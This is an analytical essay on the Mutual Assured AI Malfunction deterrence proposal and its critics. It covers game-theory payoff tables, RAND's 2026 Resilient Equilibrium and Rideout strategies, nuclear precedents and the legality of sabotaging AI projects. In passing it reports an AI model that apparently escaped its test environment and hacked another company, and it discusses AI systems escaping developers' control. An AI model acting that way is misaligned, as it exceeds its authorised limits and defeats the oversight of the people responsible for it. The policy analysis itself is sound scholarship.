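The remaining approach is to leave out people and ask what rational states would do. In March 2025, soon after the paper came out, one critic argued on a forum that MAIM can't be stable because it has no Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

In this argument, each state can cooperate by developing AI at a moderate pace, race for superintelligence, or attack its rival's project. Payoffs start at −100, for national destruction, and go up to 100 for ordinary outcomes. But the state that wins the race gets a potentially infinite payoff, and the other gets anything from −100 to nearly infinity, depending on what the winner does with its superintelligence. The critic concludes that a state should always race rather than cooperate, because an infinite payoff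 is better than anything cooperation can offer, and adds that attacking is also more attractive than cooperating.

Even with these payoffs, the claim that there is no equilibrium is too strong. If racing were always a state's best choice, both states racing would be an equilibrium, though a dangerous one. The argument could show at most that mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium.

That narrower conclusion depends on assuming that the prize is infinite, which makes any chance of winning it worth any loss. A state with even a tiny chance of winning the race wouldn't be deterred by sabotage that worked 99.9% of the time, or by the threat of nuclear war. It would be strange to count this against MAIM, since nuclear deterrence would fail the same test.

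An infinite prize also undermines the case for racing. If careful development has even a small chance of eventually reaching the same superintelligence, its average payoff is infinite too, so the calculation favors neither choice.

With finite payoffs, the answer varies. In the made-up cases below, each state gets 20 if both hold back, whereas holding back was worth nothing in the earlier illustration of RAND's objection. A state that races alone gets the prize only if its rival's sabotage fails. For simplicity, racing costs nothing.

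| Prize | Chance that sabotage works | Average result of racing alone | Better choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | Hold back |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | Race |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | Hold back |
| 1,000, but with a 20% chance that a successful project goes out of control, for a loss of 5,000 | 90% | −20 | Hold back |
| Infinite | 99.9% | Infinite | Race |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in three of the five cases. In the fourth case, sabotage is no more reliable than in the second, but the state holds back because it fears its own project. Both states racing may also be an equilibrium there, as in the earlier stag hunt.

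The option to attack changes this less than was argued on the forum. If a rival is holding back, a state that sabotages it takes on the drawbacks of an attack without preventing anything. Attacking first makes sense mainly for a state that can't tell whether its rival is cheating, or one that plans to race and wants to slow its rival.

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) studies a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, which they play once, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. This result is stable in the technical sense, but it is hardly a success for deterrence, because the states carry out their threats. The game closely resembles those Abecassis described.

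Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated play usually helps players cooperate, because they can punish a cheat in the next round. It may not help here because a breakthrough in AI could leave the loser unable to retaliate. The competition eases only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that don't do what their developers want, which could create conditions for cooperation.

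Other writers reach opposite conclusions because they start from different beliefs about the benefits of winning and the dangers of the technology. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes that the winner takes everything and the loser is finished. It concludes that both governments will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, and that each may launch an unfinished system to be first. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Another RAND model is meant to be neutral between such views. In it, a state's decision to accelerate depends on how it weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, including losing control of the AI.

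The participants in Two Moonshots divided in much the same way. Predd and colleagues report that those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

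## RAND's 2026 alternatives: restraint and resilience

Predd and colleagues reported that in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first also favored more aggressive responses. In 2026, two of the three RAND analysts who had criticized MAIM proposed strategies that could calm such people by making it less frightening to come second. Michael Mazarr called his Resilient Equilibrium, while Karl Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger called theirs AGI Rideout. Both strategies would protect AI projects from attack, whereas MAIM would leave them exposed.

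### Resilient Equilibrium

In an essay published in early 2026, no later than February 20, Mazarr tentatively proposes a strategy in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that promises alone would do little, because the two governments don't trust each other. But he sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI. The United States would also avoid using its new abilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate anyone.

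India and Pakistan similarly agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites, even when they were close to war. That's encouraging, but neither country had much to gain from bombing a reactor whose fallout might drift back across the border. A pledge about AI would be harder to keep if one government came to think that its survival depended on breaking it.

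The rest of the strategy doesn't depend on trusting the pledge. American intelligence agencies would learn as much as they could about Chinese AI and watch for misuse and for AI systems escaping control. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than tracking foreign armies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has similarly recommended that intelligence agencies improve their analysis of foreign AI and counter threats to American AI companies. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

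He mainly emphasizes resilience. AI companies would disperse, hide and defend their facilities and keep backups. The rest of the country would protect its infrastructure, greatly improve its cybersecurity and practice working with damaged systems. Another RAND exercise, about AI systems out of human control, offers some support for this. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players put stronger infrastructure among their top priorities and stressed that the work had to be done before the crisis.

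The strategy is not entirely consistent. It calls for American spies to find out as much as possible about Chinese AI while American companies conceal their own. If China followed the same advice, each country's concealment would hinder the other's spies, and the suspicion that the pledges were meant to reduce could return.

Mazarr's strategy also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country could suddenly dominate the others. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for experiments to confirm its discoveries and for factories to make its inventions. He thinks some subjects, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

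If Mazarr is right, the main danger is a series of separate harms, such as an engineered disease, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that causes damage on its own. Bombing Chinese data centers wouldn't prevent most of these. He thought the first serious cases might come within several months, and by July Daniel Kokotajlo was discussing an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked another company.

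Mazarr accepts that governments might act on a mistaken belief that AI could bring sudden dominance, and that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change the situation completely. But he sees little sign that the US or Chinese government thinks this way yet. By most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

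### The Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route AI takes, and to have as many options as possible afterward. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy doesn't try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

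China has less reason to attack American AI if an attack would achieve little. If the United States can quickly counter whatever weapons China's AI helps to invent, China gains less by being first and Americans have less reason to fear falling behind. Both governments can then be more patient. This approach requires no promises from China, so it is easier to start than Mazarr's strategy.

Frelinger and Mueller drew on developments that had stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward instead of launching missiles as soon as radar shows something coming. RAND helped make this possible when, in 1954, a team led by Albert Wohlstetter recommended keeping American bombers in the United States, where a surprise attack was less likely to destroy them, and using foreign bases mainly for refueling. Hardened silos and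 missile submarines later made American forces much harder to destroy, so a president who doubted a warning could wait.

The same idea would help with Arnold's problem of observing rival AI projects. Under MAIM, a government that fails to detect a rival's recursion may lose everything, so it has reason to attack on weak evidence. If it could survive a rival's breakthrough, it could wait for stronger evidence.

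According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM's attacks on AI infrastructure because large ones could set off a catastrophic escalation, and they doubt that states can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. The review also reports that they propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with coordination through the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office.

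The reviewer sees a contradiction here, since the intelligence center would have to notice dangerous uses of AI early even though nobody can reliably detect AGI itself. The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a new weapon usually has to be tested, produced and deployed, and spies and satellites have a fair chance of seeing that. A better algorithm may leave no trace outside a lab. But cyberweapons are much harder to detect than other weapons, because an AI could write and use them without anyone building anything physical.

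The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since backups, dispersed sites and new agencies all cost money and could slow American AI. Another RAND analyst, Jackson (2026), offers a partial answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that countries compete over the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10% a year from AI and loses 4% to such problems, while a more careful country gains 9% and loses 2%. After 20 years, the careful country has grown 3.9-fold and the other 3.2-fold. This argument works only if the competition lasts for decades, so it offers little reassurance to a country that expects to lose within two years.

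### Whether a nuclear power can afford to come second

Riding out a rival's breakthrough makes sense only if the rival can't then disarm you. The political scientist James Fearon argues that the rival couldn't. His paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and Perry World House commissioned, and so does one by Mueller. Neither Fearon nor Mueller uses the name MAIM, but both cite the paper that proposed it and discuss its main assumptions.

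Fearon says that to cancel nuclear deterrence, AI would have to give its owner either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would require the attacker to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once, without ever having tested the whole operation. If the attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive.

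The target could make this even harder by building decoys or putting missile submarines in a large lake such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't make the attacker safe, because the target could smuggle in a bomb the way criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon grants that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems in that case.

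Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more. So he sees little reason for an all-out arms race or for attacks meant to keep a rival from getting AGI first.

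This is a strong argument against the fear of conquest, but MAIM also rests on other fears. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his paper doesn't address a rival losing control of its AI. North Korea's situation also wouldn't appeal to leaders in Beijing. Delaney counted China as "almost powerless" if it stopped being a great power, even without an invasion. A Chinese government that expected to be safe from invasion but poor and dependent might still sabotage American labs.

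In his paper, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can really do. In 1941 Japan's leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position was desperate, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to lose the race decisively. Mueller therefore advises Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that AI companies have louder voices and want to attract investors. He adds that China may not want to attack, and might prefer to let Americans develop AGI first, steal what it can, and put the technology to better use.

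He sorts the ways of discouraging an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states leave their AI industries vulnerable, which he counts as reassurance. He thinks this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to private companies. But the same companies might refuse to pay for the protection that he and Frelinger recommend.

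One option he mentions is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to build data centers far from cities. A government could discourage attacks by putting likely targets near civilians, so that rivals would expect an attack to lead to escalation. The drawback is that this uses the civilians as a deterrent.

### What the collection says about arms control

The contributors disagree about whether inspections could help. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspecting a country's AI closely enough to catch cheating might reveal a great deal about its army and its economy, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the country's army. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example through digital watermarks or separate hardware. They concede that this could work only if cheating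 didn't bring a large, quick advantage, so their plan, like Mazarr's, depends on gradual progress.

Miles Brundage is more hopeful about inspections, because outsiders can track AI chips and better auditing methods could protect companies' secrets. He suggests that the United States and China might want each other's AI projects to be secure, just as each would mostly prefer the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons. That contradicts MAIM, which depends on frontier projects staying vulnerable to attack by a superpower. But Brundage also thinks the usual reasons to doubt a preemptive war are weaker for AI, because the balance of power could change within weeks or months.

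### Exposed or protected

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had protected their missiles and agreed to leave their cities exposed. RAND's analysts want AI projects to be protected like the missiles, while MAIM would leave them exposed like the cities. Mazarr says MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, not on a standing threat to do so.

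The comparison between a well-protected AI project and missile submarines is inexact. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so they were useful mainly for retaliation, and protecting them didn't threaten the Soviet ability to strike back. A well-protected AI project might be working on a vaccine, a missile defense or a way to find Chinese submarines, and China would have trouble telling which.

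How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. In a made-up example, a rival can try quiet sabotage, which counts as a loss of 5, or missiles, which count as a loss of 200 because they risk war. Stopping the leader's project is worth 20 to the rival if progress is gradual, because the leader would have gained only a small advantage, and 1,000 if progress is sudden. Protecting the project cuts the success rate of quiet sabotage from 50% to 5%, and that of missiles from 60% to 40%.

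| Leader's project | Progress | Average result of quiet sabotage | Average result of missiles | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Gradual | 5 | −188 | Quiet sabotage |
| Protected | Gradual | −4 | −192 | No attack |
| Exposed | Sudden | 495 | 400 | Quiet sabotage |
| Protected | Sudden | 45 | 200 | Missiles |

If AI progress is gradual, RAND's analysts have the better policy, because leaving AI projects exposed invites sabotage for small gains and protecting them ends it. But protecting them replaces the risk of sabotage with the risk of missile strikes if progress is sudden.

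Supporters of MAIM would add that the leader should foresee the sabotage in the third row and not race at all, in which case there would be no attack of any kind. RAND's original objection was that the leader might race anyway, since it could lose little by trying.

The last row also gives MAIM's proponents their best reply to the 2026 strategies. Hendrycks and Khoja warned in 2025 that a heavily hardened and secretive race would invite panic. Iran's experience partly supports that warning. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but Iran had another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and in June 2025 American bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs there. Hardening didn't prevent the attack, though this is weak evidence about an attack on a nuclear power.

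RAND's analysts have two ways of changing the last row. One is retaliation. If the expected cost of using missiles rose above 355, the rival would go back to quiet sabotage, even though sabotage would work only 5% of the time. Mueller argues more generally that protection can't deter attacks that cost almost nothing to try. The other way is to persuade the rival that it can live with coming second. If the rival accepted Fearon's argument and valued stopping the leader at 80 instead of 1,000, neither kind of attack would be worthwhile. So in a sudden transition, the Rideout strategy would depend more on what the rival believed about nuclear weapons than on how well the data centers were protected.

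Some protections should also be less alarming than others. China has little reason to fear better-defended American hospitals and power grids, or an American ability to trace cyberattacks to their source. Hendrycks and Khoja warn about projects that are both hardened and hidden, but a government could keep backups of its AI systems and still admit inspectors. That would remove some of the reason for panic, though if the inspectors found a recursion, no outsider could stop it quietly.

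AI 2040's *Plan A* would solve this through an international deal that combines openness with the vulnerability MAIM relies on, and delays superintelligence until 2040. No one would have to accept that vulnerability before there is an agreement.

Hendrycks, Schmidt, Wang and Khoja don't appear to have answered either of the 2026 strategies. They would probably object to Mazarr's pledge, because Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defense. A state that kept the pledge while its rival raced would give up that defense. Mazarr could answer that the state would still have its spies, its own AI and its ability to retaliate, though none of these would stop a foreign AI escaping its developers' control.

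### How gradual progress looked in 2026

A TIME essay arguing for MAIM described a nation "on the cusp" of superintelligence as an emergency for its rivals. Mazarr doubts such a moment will come. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports him on how AI has advanced so far. At Anthropic, Claude took over much more of the research within six months, but the pace of research did not suddenly leap. Progress at OpenAI was also uneven, speeding up much more in predicting text than on tests of what its models could do.

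But smooth progress can still be fast. Suppose a leader stays six months ahead of its rival and some measure of AI ability keeps doubling. The length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months in 2026.

| Time for AI ability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| Half a month | About 4,100 times |

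If automated research cut the doubling time from four months to one, the leader's advantage would grow from about 3 times to 64 times without any sudden jump or obvious threshold. Mazarr is right that ability on a test isn't the same as power, and that the need to build factories and run experiments would slow progress. This is his best argument, though it applies much better to submarines and vaccines than to hacking. The evidence from 2026 can't show how long those delays would last once AI did nearly all the research, because AI wasn't doing that yet.

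The 2025 collection included widely different timelines for advanced AI. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thought countries would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

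Kreps also questions whether slow progress is safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or want, and that faster development could be more stable if countries could observe one another's progress. The early Cold War partly supports her, since the worst crises came before the two sides understood each other's forces and limits. But she assumes moderate transparency, and a fast race among secretive labs would provide much less.

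RAND itself hasn't settled on the gradual view. In September 2026 it published a longer strategy, which Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark summarized in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark 2026). According to Clark, the strategy treats two of the main questions in this dispute as open: whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI program. It recommends spending money now to preserve as many options as possible. One option, called Deterrence, is harsher than MAIM in some ways. Under it, the United States would stop its own frontier development above certain thresholds and prevent foreign programs from continuing, destroying them if necessary.

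Keeping options open is sensible when nobody knows how fast AI will advance, but some of these options interfere with one another. A country that spends five years hiding and dispersing its data centers can't easily switch to a system where rivals must be able to see and disable them. Mazarr's strategy would also benefit from a rule for deciding when the premise of gradual AI progress has failed. A possible starting point comes from the Institute for Progress in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which calls for specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks and moving resources to safer work if it crosses that threshold. Companies could then slow the riskiest research before a foreign government had to decide whether to attack it.

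## Does publicly advocating sabotage make preventive attack more acceptable?

Most critics of MAIM ask what would happen if governments adopted it. A separate worry is that prominent people who publicly argue for sabotage could do harm by making attacks on AI projects seem normal, even if no government adopts their plan. People were already arguing about this two years before MAIM, when TIME published a much blunter proposal.

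### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, including militaries, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

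Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticized him for wanting readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the war his own policy might cause. The headline is harsh but has some basis, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. When a reporter quoted another line from the article at a White House briefing the next day, people laughed.

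Sympathetic readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about what it proposed. Some thought he meant a treaty with real enforcement, like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and worried that the public would hear a call for one country to start bombing data centers. Another reader, commenting on a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. The objection is fair, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so bombing an outsider isn't the same as punishing a member that cheats.

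Yudkowsky's plan was harsher than MAIM because it went straight to airstrikes, but it was more even-handed because the attacker would also have given up large training runs. He didn't want anyone to treat the matter as a contest between nations. Under MAIM, a state can sabotage a rival while continuing its own ordinary AI work.

The press treated the 2025 paper as a serious strategy. That could mean the idea had become more acceptable in two years, and Yudkowsky may have helped by proposing something more extreme. But AI had also improved a great deal, a former chief executive of Google had co-written the paper, and missile strikes came near the far end of its long list of options. Two articles aren't enough to tell how much each of these mattered.

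### How talk could lead to attacks

The simplest worry is that publicly advocating sabotage makes an extreme option easier to discuss. One LessWrong critic of the 2025 paper feared that many readers would conclude that diplomacy was too "aspirational" to pursue. Hendrycks hoped for a similar effect. He told Lawfare that he wanted a strategy to be available when people started asking for one.

There are some signs that people now find the subject easy to talk about. The forum essay *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* begins with a joke that blowing things up works on dams, bridges, Russian tanks and a dictator of Iran, and then describes MAIM as applying the same rule to AI. Its advice is milder, calling for more research on low-level deterrence and for avoiding measures that would make later negotiations much harder. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026),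 a September entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, attributed that proposal to the Center for a New American Security. But an AI wrote the entry, and a summary can easily turn an analysis of strikes into a recommendation, so it's poor evidence of what the think tank proposed.

Discussing an attack doesn't always make it more acceptable. In August 1950 the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites if ordered to. Public advocacy forced the government to take a position, and by the middle of the decade official American policy rejected preventive war.

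A published argument can also give a justification to a leader who has already decided to attack. In 2002 the Bush administration's National Security Strategy argued that the idea of an imminent threat should be adapted to modern weapons. Other governments could use that kind of argument too, and in May 2022 Vladimir Putin described his invasion of Ukraine as a preemptive response to aggression. Putin could probably have thought of this without the American document. The danger is still hypothetical for AI, but a government that wanted to bomb a data center for other reasons could now cite a respectable argument that it was preventing a bid for dominance.

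In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller expects a victim's response to depend partly on how outrageous the attack seems, and he expects the attacker to take this into account beforehand. If sabotage comes to seem ordinary, the victim may find it harder to justify severe retaliation, so the attacker would risk less.

Greater acceptance of sabotage might also make each attack less likely to start a war. Suppose governments would otherwise carry out one attack in a decade, with a 5% chance of starting a war, and acceptance reduced that chance to 2% per attack. Two attacks would then carry a total risk of about 4%, and three would carry about 6%. Acceptance would therefore make war less likely only if it led to no more than two attacks in the decade.

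Critics have also argued that threats encourage states to hide or protect their projects. Mazarr asked ChatGPT to summarize his alternative to MAIM and approved of the result, which included a warning that threats of disruption could encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability." Arnold had already made the point about secrecy. Mueller adds that a state expecting a preventive attack might launch its own first, against the weapons or hackers it feared.

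These reactions don't depend on the public finding sabotage acceptable. A Chinese official could find MAIM outrageous and still move a lab underground after reading about it. But governments already have reason to protect their AI projects from spies, so it would be hard to tell how much of the protection was due to MAIM.

The most speculative worry is that individuals might imitate what experts recommend to states. One forum reader who supported an enforced treaty in 2023 warned others not to treat it as "open season" on ideas that merely sounded as extreme. Yudkowsky has said he meant predictable enforcement by governments, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and wouldn't work.

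*Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, instead emphasizes how AI could lead to political violence through grievances that build up as it changes the labor market and institutions. If that's right, a person who attacks a data center is more likely to be motivated by anger about work or power than by a paper on deterrence. Fear of extinction could still be a motive. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* argues that the growing fear of AI among powerful people could itself threaten safety and stability.

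"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, discusses sabotaging data centers and training runs, but an attacker might choose people. Mueller includes AI researchers and investors among possible targets of preventive attack and notes that AI companies could even attack their commercial rivals. A state or group persuaded that a project should be stopped wouldn't necessarily use the quiet methods the paper favors.

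### Which side is the aggressor

RAND's analysts called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop that pursuit is trying to preserve a balance of power. They also say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war."

They expect rivals to see a state with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent existential threat, which would make sabotage proportionate self-defense.

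The argument's premise is about a state that already has superintelligence, but MAIM is meant to stop a state that is still trying to build it. A government can reasonably fear a state that has superintelligence and still be unsure that a state trying to build it will succeed, or that it wants to dominate anyone. The fear might justify a threat, but it doesn't show that the danger is imminent.

Calling dominance an act of war also helps other countries more than the authors may intend. Most of the leading companies planning for a recursion are American, so a Chinese official who accepted the argument could quote their executives as evidence that the United States was preparing the first hostile act. RAND's charge about being "unilateral" remains partly unanswered, because each government would decide for itself when its rival's competition had become aggression.

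Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. However, no treaty forbids superintelligence and no agency inspects for it, whereas Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors the day before Israel began bombing the country in June 2025.

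The word "preemption" is doubtful too. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence testified that American agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Iran's enrichment of uranium far beyond what its power plants needed was a good reason to worry, but many lawyers would still call an attack at that stage preventive. The campaign against Iran's program also targeted scientists as well as equipment. Assassins killed four between 2010 and 2012, and Israel openly killed several more in June 2025. Anyone who accepts the comparison should say whether it extends to killing AI researchers.

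Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because norms adapt to strategic realities. They think that once national security experts understand the danger, other people should become more accepting of disruption in self-defense, and states will have little trouble justifying it to their citizens and other governments.

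Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction agree with their critics that sabotage may become more acceptable, but they think it should. Whether they're right depends on what kind of sabotage people learn to accept. A norm that permits brief interference with a large, well-documented effort to have AI autonomously develop better AI would be much safer than one that lets governments attack any AI project they find threatening.

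Their example is mutual assured destruction (MAD), which would have sounded absurd in 1930. MAD does show how much people's ideas can change, but they changed partly toward restraint. In the early 1950s some American officials regarded atomic bombs as ordinary weapons, and over time governments became much more reluctant to use them. If ideas about AI change in a similar way, states might end up refusing to attack one another's data centers.

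### Changes in the wording

The summary that Hendrycks published with the paper, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." A later version says that such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence."

Replacing "competing" with "destabilizing" may be the more important change. Every rival's AI project is a competing one, so the original sentence could cover almost anything China or the United States does in AI. The later wording covers fewer projects, but someone still has to decide which ones are destabilizing.

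Threats were part of the argument from the start, although changing "sabotaging" to "threatening" makes the sentence sound more like deterrence and less like a forecast of attacks. In their TIME article that same week, the authors wrote that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power." The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm said a bid for dominance meets "the threat of preventive sabotage." Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he wanted the United States to develop cyberattacks on data centers "as a deterrent."

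Hendrycks and colleagues kept the original language elsewhere. They first posted the expert version of the paper on March 7, 2025, and the abstract of their April 14 revision still describes rivals responding to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage." The later sentence therefore isn't a retraction, and the wording alone can't show why they made the change.

For readers worried about normalization, the difference between threatening sabotage and carrying it out is smaller than it looks. Unless it is bluffing, a state that threatens sabotage has to prepare for it by drawing up plans, recruiting hackers and persuading its own officials that an attack would be justified.

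### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids both the use of force and the threat of it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. So a state can't make an unlawful strike lawful by describing it as deterrence.

The law is less clear about sabotage that breaks nothing physical, which is the kind that MAIM's authors prefer.

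| Act against a rival's AI project | How international law generally treats it |
|---|---|
| Missile strike on a data center | A use of force, legal only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval |
| Cyberattack that destroys chips or power equipment | Usually the same as a physical attack with similar effects |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Disputed; it may violate the other state's sovereignty without being a use of force |
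| Stealing a model | Mostly treated as spying, which international law doesn't clearly forbid |

The UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs," not whenever another state commits an "act of war," and building something isn't an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only rules a country has accepted can limit its weapons. Even if superintelligence counts as a weapon, its existence alone doesn't justify an attack.

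Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defense just before it is attacked. The traditional test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A government that has watched a recursion for two months would fail this test because it has had time to deliberate.

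Some governments use a looser test. In 2017 the British attorney general endorsed a list of factors that includes how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. This test suits MAIM better, because rivals may have no way to stop a superintelligence once it exists. But a state relying on it still needs evidence that an attack is coming, and a company could complete a recursion without its government planning to attack anyone.

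A different rule may apply if a state fears that a rival will lose control of its AI, since nobody would be planning an attack in that case either. This rule sometimes allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril." The International Court of Justice considered the rule in 1997, after Hungary abandoned work on a dam it saw as an environmental danger. The court rejected Hungary's plea, but it accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain enough.

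AI researchers disagree too much about superintelligence for a government to show that kind of certainty now. They might agree more about a particular system that had already escaped its developers. Even then, this rule can't excuse a use of force, so it might excuse quiet interference at most. The Security Council could authorize force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

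The law affects how other countries respond to an attack, even though powerful states sometimes ignore it and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept extinction to obey it. A government with a weak legal case may find it harder to keep its allies, impose sanctions or persuade the victim that its aims were limited.

### Whether precedents change the rules

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedents, and Mueller notes that they have involved nearly all the methods states might use against AI. The attackers publicly claimed a right to act in some cases and said nothing in others.

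| Attack | What the attackers said | How other governments reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Claimed self-defense and promised to do the same to other enemies that sought such weapons | The Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favor |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, 2007 | Didn't officially admit it until 2018 | Few governments objected |
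| The Stuxnet worm damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2010 | No government has officially claimed it | Little formal condemnation |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Claimed self-defense | The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself; China and Russia condemned the attacks |

Israel drew much more criticism for its 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, which it openly claimed, than for its 2007 strike on a Syrian one, about which it stayed silent. This counts somewhat against the view that publishing a doctrine makes attacks acceptable. Israel's silence in 2007 made it easier for Syria to play down the attack, and other governments didn't have to take a position on whether it was legal.

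The friendlier reaction in 2025 could be a sign that open claims have become more acceptable since 1981. But the G7 governments had spent two decades worrying about Iran's program and had their own quarrels with Iran, so published doctrine is only one of several possible explanations.

Later events can also change people's view of an attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than most outsiders had thought. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, then thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the 1981 Osirak strike for making the American war easier. Many Americans came to see the strike as a success, largely because of what they had learned about Iraq.

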